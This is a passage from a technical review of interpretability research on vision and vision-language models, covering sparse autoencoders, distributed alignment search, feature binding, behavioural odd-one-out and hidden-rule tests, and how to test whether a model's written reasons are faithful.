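Klotz and colleagues test for such failures using images with annotated attributes. For each attribute, they choose the code whose on-off pattern best matches the annotations, then add more codes as long as the match improves. The group counts as on if any of its codes is on. This works well when the concept of black has split into codes for black objects of different sizes. It seems less suited to their own example, a striped belly that splits into a code for stripes and a code for bellies, because the group would also be on for a striped wing.

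They then compare pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a solid or a striped belly, and check whether the matching group turns on or off. Among the measures they compared, only their matching score and this test reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Autoencoders with more codes matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to changes in a single attribute, so the researchers recommend a moderate number of codes.

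The usual quality measures are a poor substitute for such tests. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model describe each code from captions of the image patches that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict the code's activity in other images, and the code's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They checked this score in a user study. Established measures of interpretability did not correlate with the score or with each other.

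Trained sparse autoencoders can also do only slightly better than simple baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a fully trained autoencoder with one whose decoder directions stayed random, using vectors from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The trained version explained 85% of the variance and the random one 43%. The gap was much smaller when a single code had to predict a concept, where the trained version scored 0.72 and the random one 0.67. For editing concepts, the scores were 0.72 and 0.56. In the vision model CLIP, some trained codes in two of the four layers examined represented clearer concepts than random codes did, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

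A linear probe is another useful baseline. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a probe on a physics model predicted one property with an AUC of 0.925, although no single autoencoder code passed the tests for that property. Generated puzzles come with labels, so it makes sense to start with a probe. A sparse autoencoder is more useful for finding attributes the puzzle maker did not list.

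### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction that affects the model's answer in the way the attribute should. It works with pairs of images, a base and a source:

1. Work out what the right answer for the base image would be if it had the source image's colour and nothing else changed.
2. Run the model on both images and rotate their vectors at one layer with the same learned rotation.
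3. Replace some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's. A learned mask determines which ones.
4. Rotate the base's vector back and run the remaining layers.
5. Adjust the rotation and the mask, but not the model, until the answers match those from step 1 as often as possible.
6. Test the result on new pairs.

Encoder B shows why the rotation is necessary. The base here is a light, small shape and the source a dark, large one:

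| Vector | *u* | *v* | Brightness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Source | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's *v* | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's brightness | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Exchanging *v* changes both brightness and size. Rotating the codes first makes brightness a single coordinate, which we can exchange without changing size. So even if an encoder trained only on images mixes attributes, we can still intervene on each one separately, provided that someone can make suitable pairs.

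The main objection to DAS is that it searches for a direction that changes the answer, and might find one that does so by a route the model doesn't normally use. Other unnatural edits carry the same risk. It is therefore essential that the direction also works on new pairs and that the experiment includes a control that should fail.

### Same or different in vision transformers

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, applied DAS to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. In the first task, the model decides whether two objects in an image match in both shape and colour. In the second, it sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs have the same relation, matching or not matching. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours. The researchers fine-tuned five pretrained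 models on each task, using 6,400 images, and trained a sixth from scratch.

To find the model's representation of colour in the first task, they took a base image with two objects of the same shape but different colours, and a source image containing an object in the second object's colour. Moving only that colour into the first object should change the answer from "different" to "same". The answer for the source image was also "different", so copying that answer would not have produced this change.

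CLIP, pretrained on images with captions, and DINOv2, pretrained on images alone, had separate subspaces for shape and colour in their early layers. The other models separated the two attributes less clearly. In CLIP, exchanges from layer 5 onwards did no better than chance. As a control, the researchers took the colour or shape from the wrong object in the source image, and these exchanges failed as expected.

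CLIP seems to compare the objects after this point. Its attention mostly stays within each object in the early layers, then shifts to other objects and the background. In the second task, Lepori and colleagues trained probes to read whether a pair matched. The probes' accuracy reached its maximum at about layer 5 and stayed there. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to the representation of a matching pair reliably changed the final answer at layer 5 but not in deeper layers, even though the probe could still read the relation there.

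To test generalisation, they repeated the training with only two colours for each shape, or 32 of the 256 combinations. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations, except in the last column. That column gives the accuracy of models trained on all 256 combinations of the simple shapes when tested on realistic pictures of two objects on a table. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Model | Pretraining images (millions) | Two objects (%) | Two pairs (%) | Realistic pictures, two objects (%) |
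|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 98.5 | 94.7 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet classifier | 14.2 | 95.7 | 84.0 | 53.0 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 94.7 | 85.2 | 50.9 |
| Masked autoencoder | 1.28 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 52.4 |
| From scratch | 0 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 |

Models in which DAS could swap shape and colour more successfully also did better on unseen combinations and on new shapes and colours. But there are only six models, and the two with the clearest separation also had the most pretraining data, which could account for both results. DAS was also trained on some of the unseen combinations, which the researchers acknowledge makes the correlation less surprising. DINOv2 did no better than chance on realistic pictures, which shows that separable attributes are not sufficient.

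A second experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers trained models from scratch with up to two additional objectives. One made the model store shape and colour in separate parts of its vector, and the other made attention work first within objects and then between them. Accuracy on unseen combinations changed as follows:

| Added objective | Two objects (%) | Two pairs (%) |
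|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Separate attributes | 86.1 | 54.1 |
| Staged attention | 92.3 | 50.1 |
| Both | – | 77.4 |

Separation therefore helps a model trained from scratch, but staged attention helps more on the simpler task, and the harder task requires both. This supports a modest version of the claim that disentanglement helps generalisation, and the task resembles finding an odd panel much more than object recognition does.

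### Which colour belongs to which shape

Directions for "black" and "square" aren't enough to tell whether the square is the black object. Slot attention deals with this by giving each object its own vector. Vision-language models, which usually pass the output of a vision encoder to a language model, seem to use position instead to match features to objects.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B completes a caption that leaves out one object. At the last word, the middle layers mainly represented the missing object's position, and later layers represented its colour and shape. The position works like a symbol because it can stand for any object. For an image with four objects, the researchers swapped the model's position information for two of them and asked for the colour of one. When they made the swap in the layers that retrieve features,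 the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases.

The model makes more mistakes when objects share colours or shapes, and its position information is weaker in such images. To test whether this causes the errors, the researchers replaced the weak information with an average from images of more varied objects. This closed about half the gap in accuracy:

| Grid | Varied objects (%) | Shared features (%) | Shared features, after replacement (%) |
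|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| 4×4 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

This is a problem for odd-one-out puzzles, whose panels share most of their features by design. A model might recognise every colour and shape but assign one of them to the wrong panel, and its explanation would then describe a violation that isn't there.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) traced most of the position information in five models to the vision encoder. Probes trained on the objects' patches identified positions almost perfectly. They also worked on background patches, in strips that lined up with the objects. Exchanging whole strips reliably changed the answer, but exchanging only the objects' patches did not. An intervention on a puzzle panel could fail for the same reason if it leaves the surrounding background unchanged.

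Cui and colleagues then used the probe directions to correct the models' errors on questions about photographs, such as whether one object was to the left or right of another. Strengthening these directions corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions.

### What the answers alone reveal

Many commercial models don't allow outsiders to examine their internal representations, so researchers can vary only the input. Allen and colleagues found a moderate preference for shape when an odd shape competed with an odd colour, but it depended partly on the format. Gemini's preference for shape was stronger with pictures than with written descriptions, while Claude's was stronger with descriptions. A preference measured with descriptions therefore might not hold for the same objects in pictures. Mentioning colour before shape also made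 the models more likely to choose by colour.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 vision and vision-language models with people on tasks inspired by Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group what they see. The tasks include picking the odd colour among three marks and the odd object among three photographs. No rule determines a right answer, so the target is the choice people made.

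None of the seven open vision-language models beat a simple guessing baseline on the photographs, and only three beat it on colours. Ten of the 23 closed models beat the best model that only encodes images on photographs, and eight beat it on colours. A model that agreed with people on one task often disagreed with them on another. Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of the grouping in the open models' vision encoders reaches their answers. This is a further reason not to assume that a concept found in an encoder explains a model's answer.

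High accuracy doesn't imply human-like errors either. In a third task, recognising objects from silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four were as consistent with people in which images they got wrong as people were with each other. An explanation that sounds natural to a person may therefore be a poor guide to where a model will fail.

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) tests whether models can find a hidden rule. A model is given one image from an invented category and several from outside it, then classifies a new image as inside or outside the category. In the synthetic version, the rule is always a single shape, texture or pattern. For example, if the first image shows a striped, cat-shaped animal and the counterexamples include other striped animals, stripes alone can't define the category.

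The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on images that belong to the category and images that don't. Chance is 50%. For the first column, the model received only the labelled images. For the second, it also received the information that one shape, texture or pattern defines the category. For the last two, the researchers added a list of the attributes in each image, either generated by the model or taken from the true values.

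| Model | Images only (%) | Categories given (%) | Own attribute list (%) | True attribute list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.8 | 90.4 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71.4 | 88.6 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5 | 67.1 | 71.9 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 55.1 | 65.9 | 71.4 | 77.7 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 58.4 | 61.7 | 68.1 | 95.9 |

In 2026, the two commercial models answered correctly about 90% of the time with a strong hint and less than 75% of the time without it. Even with the hint, they did worse on patterns than on shapes. These results come from one new test, not from Raven's matrices.

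The hint may help partly because the puzzles are ambiguous. Without the hint, a model could reasonably infer that the category requires both a cat shape and stripes, and would then reject an unstriped cat that the answer key accepts. Puzzle makers who want to compare models should therefore state how many attributes a rule can involve, although this gives away part of the explanation.

The last two columns help locate the errors. InternVL3.5 is almost perfect when given the true attributes, so its main difficulty is recognising them in the images. Qwen3-VL still makes many mistakes with the true attributes but, like the other two open models, scores 100% when given the rule itself, so its main difficulty is working out the rule. Explanations from InternVL3.5 are therefore more likely to misidentify what is in an image, while those from Qwen3-VL are more likely to name the wrong attribute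 as the rule.

### Why a written reason needs its own test

A vision-language model can also write out a reason for its choice, such as "the third panel is the only black one". Like any explanation, this reason may be correct without being faithful. Allen and colleagues told their models to answer before explaining, so the explanation could not have produced the answer.

Asking a model for its reasoning before its answer lets the reasoning influence the answer, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the hidden-rule test, Ogata and colleagues asked models to describe the images, compare them and eliminate candidate attributes before answering. This raised Gemma 4's score from 60.5% to 62.5% but lowered InternVL3.5's from 58.4% to 55.2%. Both models did better, scoring 65.8% and 66.0% respectively, when the work was split into separate requests for proposing attributes, eliminating them and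 classifying the image.

Because the requests are separate, one can also test the written reasoning by replacing "stripes" with "cat shape" in the list of remaining attributes before the final request. If the answer doesn't change on images where the two attributes imply different answers, the model is probably not using the list.

One of Ogata and colleagues' examples uses photographs of newly described species. A model identified a barbel, a whisker-like organ near the mouth, as the distinguishing feature and classified every new image correctly. This explanation fits the images, but the model might have relied on something else that the same animals share. Removing the barbel from a photograph would test this more directly than counting correct answers.

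The intervention test can also be used on the reasons a model writes for its answer to a puzzle, but the researcher redraws a panel instead of editing a code. The researcher corrects the attribute that the model named and asks again, then changes a different attribute as a control. Each question should be asked in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and repeated several times, because answers can vary. Allen and colleagues' puzzles would be well suited to this test. If a model says it chose an object for its shape, giving that object the same shape as the others should make the model choose the object with the odd colour instead.
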